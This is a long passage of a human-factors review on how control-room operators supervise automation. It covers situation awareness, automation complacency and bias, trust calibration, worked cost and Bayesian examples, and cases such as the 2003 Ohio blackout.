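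An isolated remote workstation therefore needs a substitute, such as an open voice line or a shared log that shows what each person is doing. These are likely to be imperfect. A log shows a decision only after someone has typed it in, whereas a colleague in the same room can hear it being made.

Centralisation can also bring people within earshot of each other. The Middlesbrough signallers who moved to York were further from the track but shared a building with other signallers. The loss of overhearing is therefore an argument against putting controllers in separate rooms or at home, but only a weak one against a large shared control room. Heath and Luff did not measure how many mistakes overhearing prevented, so the size of the loss is unknown.

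### Ships without a crew

Moving control of a ship ashore removes the people who could feel it move. Sailors use the term "ship sense" for what they learn from vibration, balance and other bodily cues. *Advancing maritime technology* cites research in which sight provided most of the information that navigators used, followed by balance, the sense of heat and cold, sound and smell. A camera can replace some of what a navigator sees, but operators in a shore control centre normally can't feel the ship's motion.

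In return, operators on shore get some information that a crew would lack. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes ships with night-vision cameras, laser ranging and underwater sensors, and small drones that can fly ahead. Remote operators also don't get seasick, and they can sleep at home. Tiredness also reduces sailors' situation awareness, so this could matter as much as no longer feeling the ship vibrate.

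Choosing what to put on the screen is hard. Arholm describes a study that asked six bridge officers what they would need to know on shore, and they produced 165 items. An operator with six ships would have 990. Leaving most of them out would make the screen readable, but the operator might lack the item that explains a problem. Other researchers tried copying a ship's bridge into the shore centre, but it didn't work well.

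The figure of six ships comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships. It suggested that an operator should spend five minutes actively monitoring each ship and then 30 minutes passively monitoring all of them. With six ships, that makes a one-hour cycle in which each ship goes 55 minutes between active checks. A ship sailing at 12 knots covers 11 nautical miles in that time. Arholm notes that MUNIN did not explain how it had tested the number or the routine, and that it marked the results as inconclusive.

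Arholm tested the number in a small study. Thirteen men with some experience of navigation monitored one, three or six simulated ships through four scenarios. The first was uneventful, to build their trust in the automation, and the other three contained a deliberate incident. The groups with three and six ships reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload than the group with one.

The study had only about four people in each group and used a first version of the control centre, so it can't establish how many ships one person can safely watch. A better interface might raise the limit. But participants were already struggling with three ships, so six was too optimistic a starting assumption for that interface.

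The right number of ships per operator also depends on what the operator has to do when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that the risk of unsafe human actions was concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An operator may be able to watch six ships sailing normally, but once they take direct control of one, somebody else needs to watch the other five.

### Loaders underground

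Automated mining is further along than crewless shipping, so its problems are more mundane. In research published in 2026, control-room staff who supervised automated loaders, which scoop up and carry ore, relied heavily on visual alarms. They no longer had the sounds and vibrations a driver gets from the machine, and Wi-Fi dropouts could interrupt the information they still received.

The control-room operators' picture of the mine also depended on people underground, who refuelled the loaders and cleaned dust off the cameras. Before collecting a loader, an underground worker needed to know what the control-room operator had been doing in that area, but the quality of handovers varied. Control-room staff mostly spoke to supervisors, dispatchers and technicians. They said they felt isolated, partly because the underground crew worked a different shift, and some had lost interest in the weekly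 meeting.

Automation did not always make the job easier. Some operators found long periods of monitoring more mentally demanding, although workloads varied. The researchers relied on operators' accounts, so they could not say how much the isolation affected safety. Some of these problems have fairly cheap remedies. A mine could put the two crews on the same shift or require a proper handover before anyone approaches a loader, without changing the display.

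### Testing the displays

Designers often try to restore the broad view with an overview display, a single screen that shows the condition of a whole plant. More detailed screens for each unit and piece of equipment are on the levels below it. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, compared three overview displays by asking 48 experienced control-room operators to spot when the process went off course while managing a second task.

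The first design, Calm Water, left a space blank until a value moved away from normal. A coloured tag then appeared, and its distance from a central line showed the size of the deviation. Heat Map used coloured blocks to show present and past conditions. Visual Thesaurus used a different shape for each type of measurement, with coloured outlines for abnormal values.

Operators generally did best with Calm Water and preferred it. They were slowest with Visual Thesaurus and found it the most work. But Visual Thesaurus helped them somewhat to understand the plant, and their understanding with it improved from the first trial to the second. A company that tested the displays for only a few minutes, or measured only how quickly operators spotted deviations, would probably miss this.

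Calm Water also shares a weakness with silent alarms, since a blank space may look the same when the sensor behind it has failed.

*Advancing maritime technology* compared a screen that showed engineers every reading with one that showed only the most important readings and hid the rest behind a click. With the full screen, the engineers noticed two of the four simulated faults significantly faster and were significantly more likely to recognise them. The differences for the other two faults were not statistically significant. Each fault affected at least one reading visible on both screens, so the engineers could in principle have caught every fault without clicking. The clicking seems to have taken attention away from monitoring, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings would suggest. The engineers did the test over Zoom on 14-inch displays, so the results might differ in a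 control room with more display space.

Another approach is to show how readings relate to each other. Ecological displays do this by drawing the physical limits on a process, such as the balance between flow into and out of a tank. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested these displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The operators were markedly better at monitoring for unanticipated events than they were with ordinary plant diagrams, but the displays made no difference on other tasks. If this result holds elsewhere, the displays would still be useful, because engineers can write alarms and procedures only for the faults they expect.

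Control rooms have usually grown by adding one program after another. In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) studied the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the power grid in eastern and southern Australia. Each desk has seven screens, plus a smaller one and a telephone. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to record where two operators looked during training scenarios.

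To investigate an alarm, one of the operators started with the alarm list, then went to a diagram of the grid, the electricity market software and the SCADA system. These programs were poorly integrated and displayed information inconsistently, so the operator had to piece the situation together. In one three-minute period, the two operators looked at different programs at different times, which suggests there was no single obvious order in which to check them.

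Goodwin and colleagues used these recordings, observations in the live control room and workshops with staff to draw up 25 guidelines for designing better displays, including displays that use AI. These sources make the guidelines a good description of what gets in operators' way, but two operators are too few to show which changes would help most. Eye tracking also can't show whether a person took in a number they looked at.

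### A cause or a label?

Accident reports often blame a loss of situation awareness. *Advancing maritime technology* cites one review that found a lack of awareness of the plant's condition was a driving cause in 18 of 41 nuclear incidents. Critics think such counts explain very little.

The psychologist John Flach warned in the 1990s that explaining accidents by a loss of situation awareness can be circular. An investigator infers from an operator's mistake that the operator lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the mistake. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, later argued that terms like "situation awareness" replace one label with another and are too vague to prove wrong. The investigator also knows how the accident ended, so knows which of a hundred readings the operator should have noticed.

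At Three Mile Island, a misleading light and gaps in training help explain why the operators did not realise that a valve was open, and both suggest remedies. Saying that the operators "lost situation awareness" adds nothing to this explanation, and it makes the accident sound like their fault.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, leading researchers on automation, defended the concept of situation awareness. They argued that it is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it, and that knowing what kind of awareness is missing helps in choosing a remedy. An operator who never saw a reading may need a more visible display, while one who saw it but misunderstood it may need training.

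The experiments give this defence some support. Researchers can use a freeze to detect a misunderstanding before anything goes wrong, rather than inferring it from an accident. In Vargas's comparison, one display was best for spotting deviations, but a different one showed benefits for understanding. This could not have happened if awareness were just another name for good performance. But the result also casts doubt on the assumption that better awareness always leads to better performance.

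Measuring situation awareness can still leave the reasoning circular. *Advancing maritime technology* used the answers to four of its comprehension questions to calculate how often engineers detected faults, and also counted those answers towards the engineers' situation awareness scores. A link between the two results would therefore mean very little, although response times were a separate measure.

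The criticism therefore applies most strongly to accident reports and less strongly to experiments that measure awareness separately from the outcome. An investigator can still use the term safely by saying which fact the operator lacked, whether it was available at the time, and what made it hard to notice or understand.

### Whose awareness?

A different objection is that situation awareness may belong to the whole team and its tools, including the logbook, the phone line and the alarm that somebody has reset as a reminder, rather than to one person. On the Underground, the controller knew what was happening to the trains, the assistant knew what passengers had been told, and each could pick up what they needed from the other. If a researcher had stopped the work and questioned the assistant about train movements, the assistant might have scored badly even though the work was going well.

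Other field studies suggest the same. Carvalho (2005) studied nuclear operators at work and listed skill in working together among their needs, along with the ability to build situation awareness and deal with distractions. Luff and Heath (*Surveying the Scene*, 1999) found that staff watching closed-circuit television on the Underground actively surveyed the stations. A related paper describes how the staff used what they saw to start working with colleagues.

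This view is useful for planning a remote control centre because it draws attention to what a test of individuals would miss. Each controller might score as well in the new building as in the old one, even though they no longer overhear the phone calls.

But information spread across a team only helps if it reaches someone who can use it. At Texas City, the staff and their screens together had enough information to cast serious doubt on the level reading, but nobody in the control room had put it together. A freeze probe asking the controller how much liquid was in the tower would have shown this.

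## Automation complacency and how it is measured

Endsley and Kiris considered complacency as a reason people recover slowly when automation fails, and preferred another explanation. But complacency has its own research literature, and accident investigators often use the word.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the likelihood of its failure and the potential harm from its failure warrant. A controller who compares a tank gauge with a second reading once a week isn't complacent if the gauge sticks once in ten years and a stuck gauge does little harm, but one who checks every hour may be complacent if the gauge sticks most days and the tank holds gasoline.

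In everyday use, "complacency" describes a state of mind. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from US pilots and air traffic controllers, defines it as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ..." (cited in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). This definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a lapse (non-vigilance) and a belief (that the system is in a satisfactory state). Researchers can observe only the lapse, and people can check too little without feeling self-satisfied.

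### Complacency, automation bias and tiredness

Automation bias means following an automated cue or recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where someone does nothing because the computer raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice. For example, a controller makes an error of commission if a diagnostic program wrongly identifies pump A as the cause of a pressure drop and the controller shuts it down without looking at the readings that point to pump B.

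Complacency is mainly about how often people check a system, and automation bias is about what they do with its output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. For example, a controller who misses a high tank level because the alarm stayed silent has made an error of omission, and may have made it because they didn't check the level.

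Tiredness is easier to separate from complacency, at least in principle. Watching for rare signals is hard work, even if the watcher looks idle. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people became more restless, tired and sleepy during a watch, and reported more headaches. On this view, they miss signals because long, effortful attention has drained their capacity. A tired controller may keep looking at the gauge but fail to take it in, while a complacent one has enough attention but directs it elsewhere. A rest break should help the tired controller but not necessarily the complacent one.

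An ordinary lapse needs neither explanation. Someone may look away to answer the phone just as a value jumps, and one such miss does not show how well they usually check.

### Forty people and a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel in a set of tanks by hand. A computer routine handled faults on the engine gauges, but participants also had to watch the gauges and step in when the routine missed a fault.

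The experiment had four 30-minute sessions, with 16 faults in every ten-minute block. The routine always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some people and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

People who worked with a routine whose reliability alternated noticed 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those whose routine had constant reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

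Average reliability can't explain the gap. The people watching the alternating routine did best, even though it caught about 72% of faults overall, which was between the rates for the two constant routines. Consistency seems to have mattered more. People appear to have settled on how much attention a routine needed if it behaved the same way in every block, and then given it too little, whereas they kept watching the routine that changed.

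In the other experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They were very efficient at noticing the faults that the automated routine missed, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. So the faults were not too faint to see, and the poor performance depended on having other tasks to do. The result also counts against simple tiredness, because vigilance researchers expect detection to fall during a long watch with a single task.

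The experiment's main weakness as a guide to control rooms is that the automation failed too often. Even the more reliable constant routine missed two faults every ten minutes, or 24 in two hours, and a refinery would remove a gauge that unreliable. The failures that worry plant managers might happen once a year, and a two-hour experiment can't reproduce a year of operation without a failure.

### Where the attention goes

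Parasuraman and Manzey explain these results by how people divide their limited attention. Manual tasks suffer visibly when neglected. If the person stops steering, for example, the marker drifts off target at once. An automated task usually carries on without supervision, so people naturally save effort by watching it less.

Each time a person skips a check and nothing happens, skipping the next one tends to seem more reasonable. A failure with obvious consequences can reverse this, but only if somebody notices it. In an ordinary year, people at a well-run plant mostly learn from experience that checking was unnecessary.

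This account fits the finding that the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, because people then had nothing else to attend to. It also fits the aviation incidents in an analysis by Jones and Endsley, which Gawron describes. The analysis covered 143 reports made between 1986 and 1992, in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category, so many monitoring failures that look like complacency may come from having too much to do.

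Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affected both novices and experts, and that simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing, although they could have turned it off and done the task themselves.

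In an earlier version of that experiment, only 35% of students used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under a heavy workload, so the experiment doesn't show that people rely on automation whenever they can. Many of the students would have done better to use the aid more when it was 90% reliable.

People can also look at something without attending to it. In later experiments on automated decision aids, Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked at readings that contradicted the computer's advice but followed the advice anyway, apparently without taking in the contradiction. Telling controllers to look at more screens would not help in such cases.

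### When is a missed failure complacent?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise automated systems, raised a more basic objection in 2000. A person with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails, even if they divide their attention perfectly. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the person was checking less often than optimal. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

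Suppose a controller checks a gauge every T hours, and each check imposes a burden c, mostly time taken from other work. The hourly burden of checking is then c/T.

Failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, and each one costs d for every hour that nobody notices it. A failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the next check finds it. Undetected failures therefore cost λdT/2 per hour, and the total hourly cost is

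c/T + λdT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when c/T² equals λd/2, which gives

T = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose a check costs $1, an undetected failure costs $200 an hour, and failures occur once every 100 hours (λ = 0.01). The best interval between checks is then √(2/2), or one hour. If better gauges make failures ten times rarer, it rises to √10, or about 3.2 hours.

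| True failures per 1,000 hours | Failures per 1,000 hours the controller assumes | Interval between checks | Average delay in finding a failure | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | $2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 hours | 95 minutes | $0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 hours | 95 minutes | $3.48 |

With the better gauges, the controller takes three times as long to find each failure, yet the total cost falls by more than two-thirds. If a researcher counted a failure as detected only when the controller found it within 30 minutes, the detection rate would drop from 50% to about 16%. The drop would look like complacency caused by reliable automation, even though the controller followed the best policy throughout.

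The last row of the table is a real case of complacency. The controller assumes that the old gauges are as good as the new ones and checks them every 3.2 hours, which costs 74% more than checking hourly. A controller with the new gauges would check just as often, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how often the gauges fail.

Mild complacency is hard to detect even with that information. Checking every 90 minutes when the best interval is an hour raises the total cost by only about 8%, so a researcher would need very good estimates of the costs before calling the longer interval a mistake.

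The formula also allows a different reading of the 1993 results. If each check takes four times as much away from other work, the best interval between checks doubles. People who were steering and managing fuel had to neglect those tasks whenever they looked at the gauges, while people with nothing else to do could look constantly and give up almost nothing. Even a sensible person would therefore have missed more faults in the first situation. The gap between constant and variable reliability is harder to explain this way, since a routine that always misses seven faults in 16 gives people plenty of reason to check it.

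The formula makes some assumptions that are unrealistic for a control room, namely that each check reveals any failure and that harm builds up at a steady rate. A stuck tank gauge may do no harm until the tank overflows. If the tank would overflow 40 minutes after the gauge stuck, a controller who checked once an hour would be too late one time in three. For such dangers, the time available to prevent the accident is a better guide to how often to check.

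An older standard, from signal theory, requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest change being monitored. A pressure that rises and falls every ten minutes would need checking at least every five. People depart from this rule because they also look more often at dials that stand out and less often at ones that take effort to reach. Even a conscientious controller may therefore check a poorly placed gauge too rarely, which supports Moray and Inagaki's point about design.

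Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to work out the best checking strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In their model, this strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This result differs from that of the simple formula above, so whether a person is judged complacent can depend on how the researcher defines the penalties in the model.

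Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to earlier data. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as would be expected if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency was not a fitting explanation for the poor monitoring.

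This weakens the usual interpretation of the laboratory results, but the practical problem remains, because people with constant, reliable automation still monitored it badly by the model's standard. They may have been slow to learn how to divide their attention well. If so, more practice on the combined tasks might help them more than warnings about complacency.

### Checks, glances and questionnaires

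Detection rates alone are ambiguous, so researchers have looked for more direct measures, such as recording which information people look at before they accept an automated system's output. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with a simulated process plant and a program that diagnosed faults. They knew in advance what information was needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could calculate how much of it a person had opened. Someone who needed four readings and opened one had checked too little, whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

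This method avoids much of Moray and Inagaki's objection because it doesn't depend on the person missing anything. It works best when the correct set of checks is fairly obvious, as in a diagnosis, and less well for a controller watching a whole refinery, where nobody has written down how often each of several hundred values should be checked.

Eye tracking gives similar evidence for displays that people can check without opening anything. Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with a program that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. It improved their performance only when it caught every conflict. When the program missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it tended to have looked at the radar less. This doesn't establish how much they should have looked.

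Questionnaires are cheaper but measure something vaguer. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item scale of "complacency potential", a person's tendency to become complacent, and tested it on 139 undergraduates and then another 175. One item states that people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. Agreeing with it shows a favourable attitude to automation, which may or may not affect how closely someone monitors a gauge.

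The scale has some predictive value. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored above the median for complacency did worse at monitoring.

But they also did worse at steering, which was not automated. The complacency scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday slips, such as failing to notice road signs, so the two shared about half their variance. The scale may partly measure absent-mindedness. A company that used it to choose controllers might select more attentive people, but would not know whether they were less complacent about automation.

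### The charge that complacency is a folk label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but explains nothing. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also considered it unfalsifiable and too easy to apply to situations it was never meant to cover.

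Complacency is vaguely defined. *Complacency* (2024), an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists definitions that equate it with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and even a loss of situation awareness. These definitions replace one disputed label with another. The article also notes that under-checking is hard to establish because it is very difficult to define the best rate of checking rigorously. Even a person who checks often enough may miss a signal that is faint or surrounded by noise.

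Accident statistics give some support to the complaint that "complacency" is overused as an explanation. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, appearing in 75% of them. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, acknowledges that this classification may have been a convenient label.

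One of the near misses took place close to Doncaster on May 14, 2015. A team had walked back along the line from their work site without anyone stopping the trains. Nothing had happened, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor. Their description is believable, but no automated system was involved, so an experiment on engine gauges has little relevance to it.

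Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two narrower questions: did people fail to see the risk, or did they see it and accept it? The distinction would also be useful in a control room. A controller who doesn't know that a gauge sticks needs to be told, but one who knows and thinks meeting the loading schedule matters more may be responding to the company's priorities, which a lecture on staying alert wouldn't address.

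Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in the 2008 article in which they also defended situation awareness. They wrote mainly about trust, the attitude that usually accompanies complacency, and argued that a large body of experiments supports the concept. Researchers can measure trust through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can use it to make falsifiable numerical predictions.

The experiments mostly support the reply that the idea of complacency can be proved wrong. The 1993 study could have found equally poor detection when people had only the gauges to watch, which would have counted against the attentional account. Bagheri and Jamieson did find data that conflicted with the idea of complacency.

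As with situation awareness, Dekker and Hollnagel's argument is stronger for accident reports, because an investigator rarely knows how often an operator had been checking before the accident or how often they should have been. At Texas City, asking someone to read the dirty sight glass would have achieved nothing, while comparing the two flow readings would have been easy and informative. Calling the controller complacent hides this difference. An investigator can find a possible remedy by asking which check he skipped, how much effort it would have taken and what it would have revealed.

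### From the laboratory to the control room

Most of the classic experiments used students and simple tasks, so studies with working controllers deserve extra weight. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson) tested expert participants on a realistic simulation of British rail signalling with three levels of automation.

At the lowest level of automation, the signaller set every train's route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed paths automatically, and the signaller intervened when one needed to go another way. At the highest level, a system called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to select routes and determine which train should go first. Participants worked through both normal and disrupted running.

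Participants' perceived workload fell as automation increased, including during disruption. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Balfe and colleagues considered this a strong case for automation, though they thought the middle level might bring much of the benefit at a lower cost. The workload result is particularly encouraging because their earlier interviews with signallers had suggested that automation increased workload during disruption, and that working out what it would do next might add to mental workload.

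These results show that automation can help experts, but they don't settle whether it makes them complacent. A disrupted timetable is obvious to everyone in the room, while complacency matters most when the automation fails without obvious signs. Balfe and colleagues measured performance, workload and activity, but not situation awareness, because they lacked a validated tool for measuring it in signalling.

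Railways also have a second safeguard, the interlocking, which stops both signallers and Automatic Route Setting from setting conflicting routes. A poor routing decision will therefore normally cause a delay and not a collision. This makes d small in the formula, so a signaller who checks the automation only occasionally may be getting it about right. A controller whose only protection is a single tank gauge has much less reason to check so rarely. Earlier observations by the same researchers fit this account. Signallers switched between sitting upright to monitor actively and leaning back to monitor passively, and the quality of the automation seemed to drive how they monitored.

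Other studies suggest that people check less when automation does more. Röttger, Bali and Manzey found that operators sampled information and intervened less often with higher levels of automated support. Experienced pilots in a simulator monitored their automation settings less closely than basic flight values such as speed and height. The reduction in checking therefore seems to occur in professionals as well as students. It is much less certain whether they check less than they should.

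AI advice raises the same difficulty. *Managing the unexpected* analyses how people responded to alarms in the simulated formaldehyde plant, using data from 87 of the 92 participants. One group had on-screen procedures and prioritised alarms. Another also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and suggested a short list of steps.

The AI advice helped mainly in the two simpler scenarios, where the people who had it reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner and set off fewer alarms. In the hardest scenario, where the reactor risked overheating and alarms flooded the screen, the advice made little difference, except that people who had it acknowledged more alarms. The rate of outright errors did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario.

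The people with AI advice also opened fewer written procedures in the simplest scenario. *Managing the unexpected* interprets this as a sign that the advice was more streamlined and tailored. Someone studying complacency could read the same log entries as a sign that people had stopped checking. Both may be true, because skipping the procedure saves time when the advice is right but removes a safeguard when it is wrong.

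An experiment could separate the two by having the AI give a plausible but wrong recommendation after a long run of good ones, and recording what people looked at before they followed it. The comparison between the groups was designed to measure how much the advice helped, so it can't show how people would have coped with bad advice. Veterans might also check more than these students did, because of their experience, or less, after watching the system get it right for years.

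### Letting trainees see the automation fail

If complacency comes partly from never seeing automation fail, one remedy is to make it fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in their 2008 experiment with 24 people. Some were only told that the diagnostic program might make mistakes, while others saw it give a wrong diagnosis during training.

People who had seen the program fail later checked significantly more of the information needed to confirm its advice. Warning people about possible errors was less effective. This fits the attentional account, since a warning doesn't undo what people learn from a long run of successful shortcuts.

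The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and it did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed one had tended to check particularly little, though some others also checked too little and made no error. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to estimate precisely how many bad decisions the training would prevent.

This can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Exposure to failures may make people check more without guaranteeing that they will recognise a contradiction when they see it. Practice without failures doesn't have the same effect, because a trainee who spends 50 hours with a gauge that always works gets better at the task but has even less reason to check the gauge.

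The effect may not last. Participants were tested soon after their training, whereas a controller may go years between real failures. If each uneventful shift weakens the lesson, a company would need to repeat it. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see "threats" far more often than they otherwise would and supervisors learn how many they catch.

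A control room could run a similar test in a simulator by freezing the tank-level reading while fuel is still flowing in, or by disabling a high-level alarm. Testing on the live display would be riskier because a controller might shut a real valve in response to an invented fault, or dismiss a real fault as another test.

Another option is to hand the task back to people from time to time. In a 1996 experiment on a similar flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the automated gauges to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a session. People were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. Temporary manual control also gives them practice at the task, though it reduces the workload savings that justified the automation.

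Training can also lead people to check instruments far too often, because a trainee who sees a gauge fail three times in a week may expect it to fail that often in service. In the worked example, someone who checked the better gauges every hour, as if they were still the old ones, would pay $1.10 an hour instead of $0.63. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling people how often each instrument has actually failed, as well as showing them what a failure looks like. The plant would need to keep these figures and show them to controllers.

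## Over-trust when the screen and the field disagree

A controller who knows how often a gauge fails can work out how often to check it on an ordinary shift. The decision is harder when someone at the site phones to report trouble but the screen looks normal, because the controller then has to weigh conflicting evidence.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

People use "trusting the screen" to mean either believing it or acting on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses separate terms for the two. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation that is uncertain and where they could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on or deciding not to send anyone to look. Reliability is how consistently the system does its job, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

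Trust affects reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automated controller but not have time to switch it on. Another may distrust a gauge but still go by it because it is the only one, or because a supervisor has told them to carry on. A record of what an operator did is therefore not enough to show over-trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds that level, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

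A questionnaire is a poor way to find out who over-trusts a display, because studies disagree about whether people who are more inclined to trust automation are worse at supervising it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People with high scores on the complacency questionnaire noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Prinzel and colleagues later found the opposite.

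Calibration also depends on what the person is trusting. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for trust that changes when the situation affects what the system can do. An average reliability figure hides differences between parts and between situations. Suppose a tank gauge reads correctly for 8,750 hours a year and wrongly for the ten hours when the tank is too full. It is right 99.9% of the time because the tank is running normally nearly all year, but it is useless for preventing an overflow.

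### A normal screen and a worried call

In an invented case, a field worker phones to report trouble while the controller's screen looks normal. Without either piece of evidence, the chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. The screen looks normal in 5% of faults and in 99% of normal operation. The worker reports trouble in 60% of faults and in 1% of normal operation.

The weight of each report is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the report would occur if there were a fault, divided by how often it would occur if there were none. For the normal screen this is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. For the call it is 0.60/0.01, or 60. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives the new odds:

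(1/999) × 0.0505 × 60 ≈ 0.003

Odds this small are almost equal to the probability, so the chance of a fault is about 0.3%.

Now suppose the fault often disables the sensor, so the screen looks normal in half of all faults. The screen's likelihood ratio then rises to about 0.5, and the chance of a fault after the call is about 3%.

| What the controller has | Chance of a fault if the screen looks normal in 5% of faults | Chance of a fault if the screen looks normal in 50% of faults |
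|---|---|---|
| Neither report | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Normal screen only | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Normal screen and a call | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Call only, with no working screen | 5.7% | 5.7% |

If a missed fault costs 1,000 times as much as a check, and a check always finds the fault in time, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.1%. With either screen, the call therefore justifies a check, but a normal reading without a call does not.

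The two screens are right 99.00% and 98.95% of the time, but the chance of a fault after the call differs nearly tenfold between them. A company that monitored only average accuracy could easily miss this difference.

Over-trust here means treating the poor screen as if it were the good one, and so believing the chance of a fault is 0.3% when it is 3%. This mistake changes the decision only if a missed fault costs between about 34 and 330 times as much as a check. Outside that range both probabilities lead to the same decision, which is not to check below it and to check above it. A controller who ignores the call when a missed fault costs 1,000 times as much as a check must be making a bigger mistake, such as treating a normal screen as proof that there is no fault or giving the caller no weight.

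This mistake is easy to keep making because, with the good screen, a controller who ignored every such call would be right about 99.7% of the time and would probably come to think of the callers as nervous.

The result depends on how often workers report trouble when nothing is wrong. If they did so in more than about 3% of normal operation, instead of 1%, the good screen would outweigh the call and a check would no longer be justified. With the poor screen, the call would justify a check until false reports reached about 30%. People at the site judge some conditions much better than others, so no single rate will fit every caller.

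The calculation also assumes that the two reports are independent once we know whether there is a fault. This may be wrong in either direction. If the worker's report comes from the same float as the screen's, as it could have at CAPECO, they are the same reading. The faults that the sensor misses may also be hard for people to notice. If the worker reported only 20% of the faults that left the good screen looking normal, the chance of a fault after the call would fall to about 0.1%, and checking would only just break even.

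With the good screen, a second call that is independent of the first would raise the chance of a fault from 0.3% to about 15%. A second call from a worker who heard the same bang as the first caller would add much less.

### Ohio, 2003: no alarms and a ringing phone

On August 14, 2003, the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received its last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m. The alarm software then stalled, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm to warn operators if the alarm system itself failed. Most of the computer system kept collecting accurate data, so an operator who opened the right screen could still have seen which lines were out.

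At 2:27 p.m. a high-voltage line touched a tree, disconnected and then reconnected. American Electric Power (AEP), the company at the other end of the line, phoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. They discussed the call at 2:51 p.m. but did not pursue it. AEP phoned again at 3:19 p.m. with confirmation from its own equipment, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that they'd had no alarms and so saw no problem.

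Another line failed at 3:05 p.m. and a third at 3:32 p.m. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant then phoned three times in just over ten minutes. In the first call the operator reported a spike on the plant's main transformer, and in the second said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." FirstEnergy's staff had begun to think something was wrong, but one of them supposed it was "somebody else's problem".

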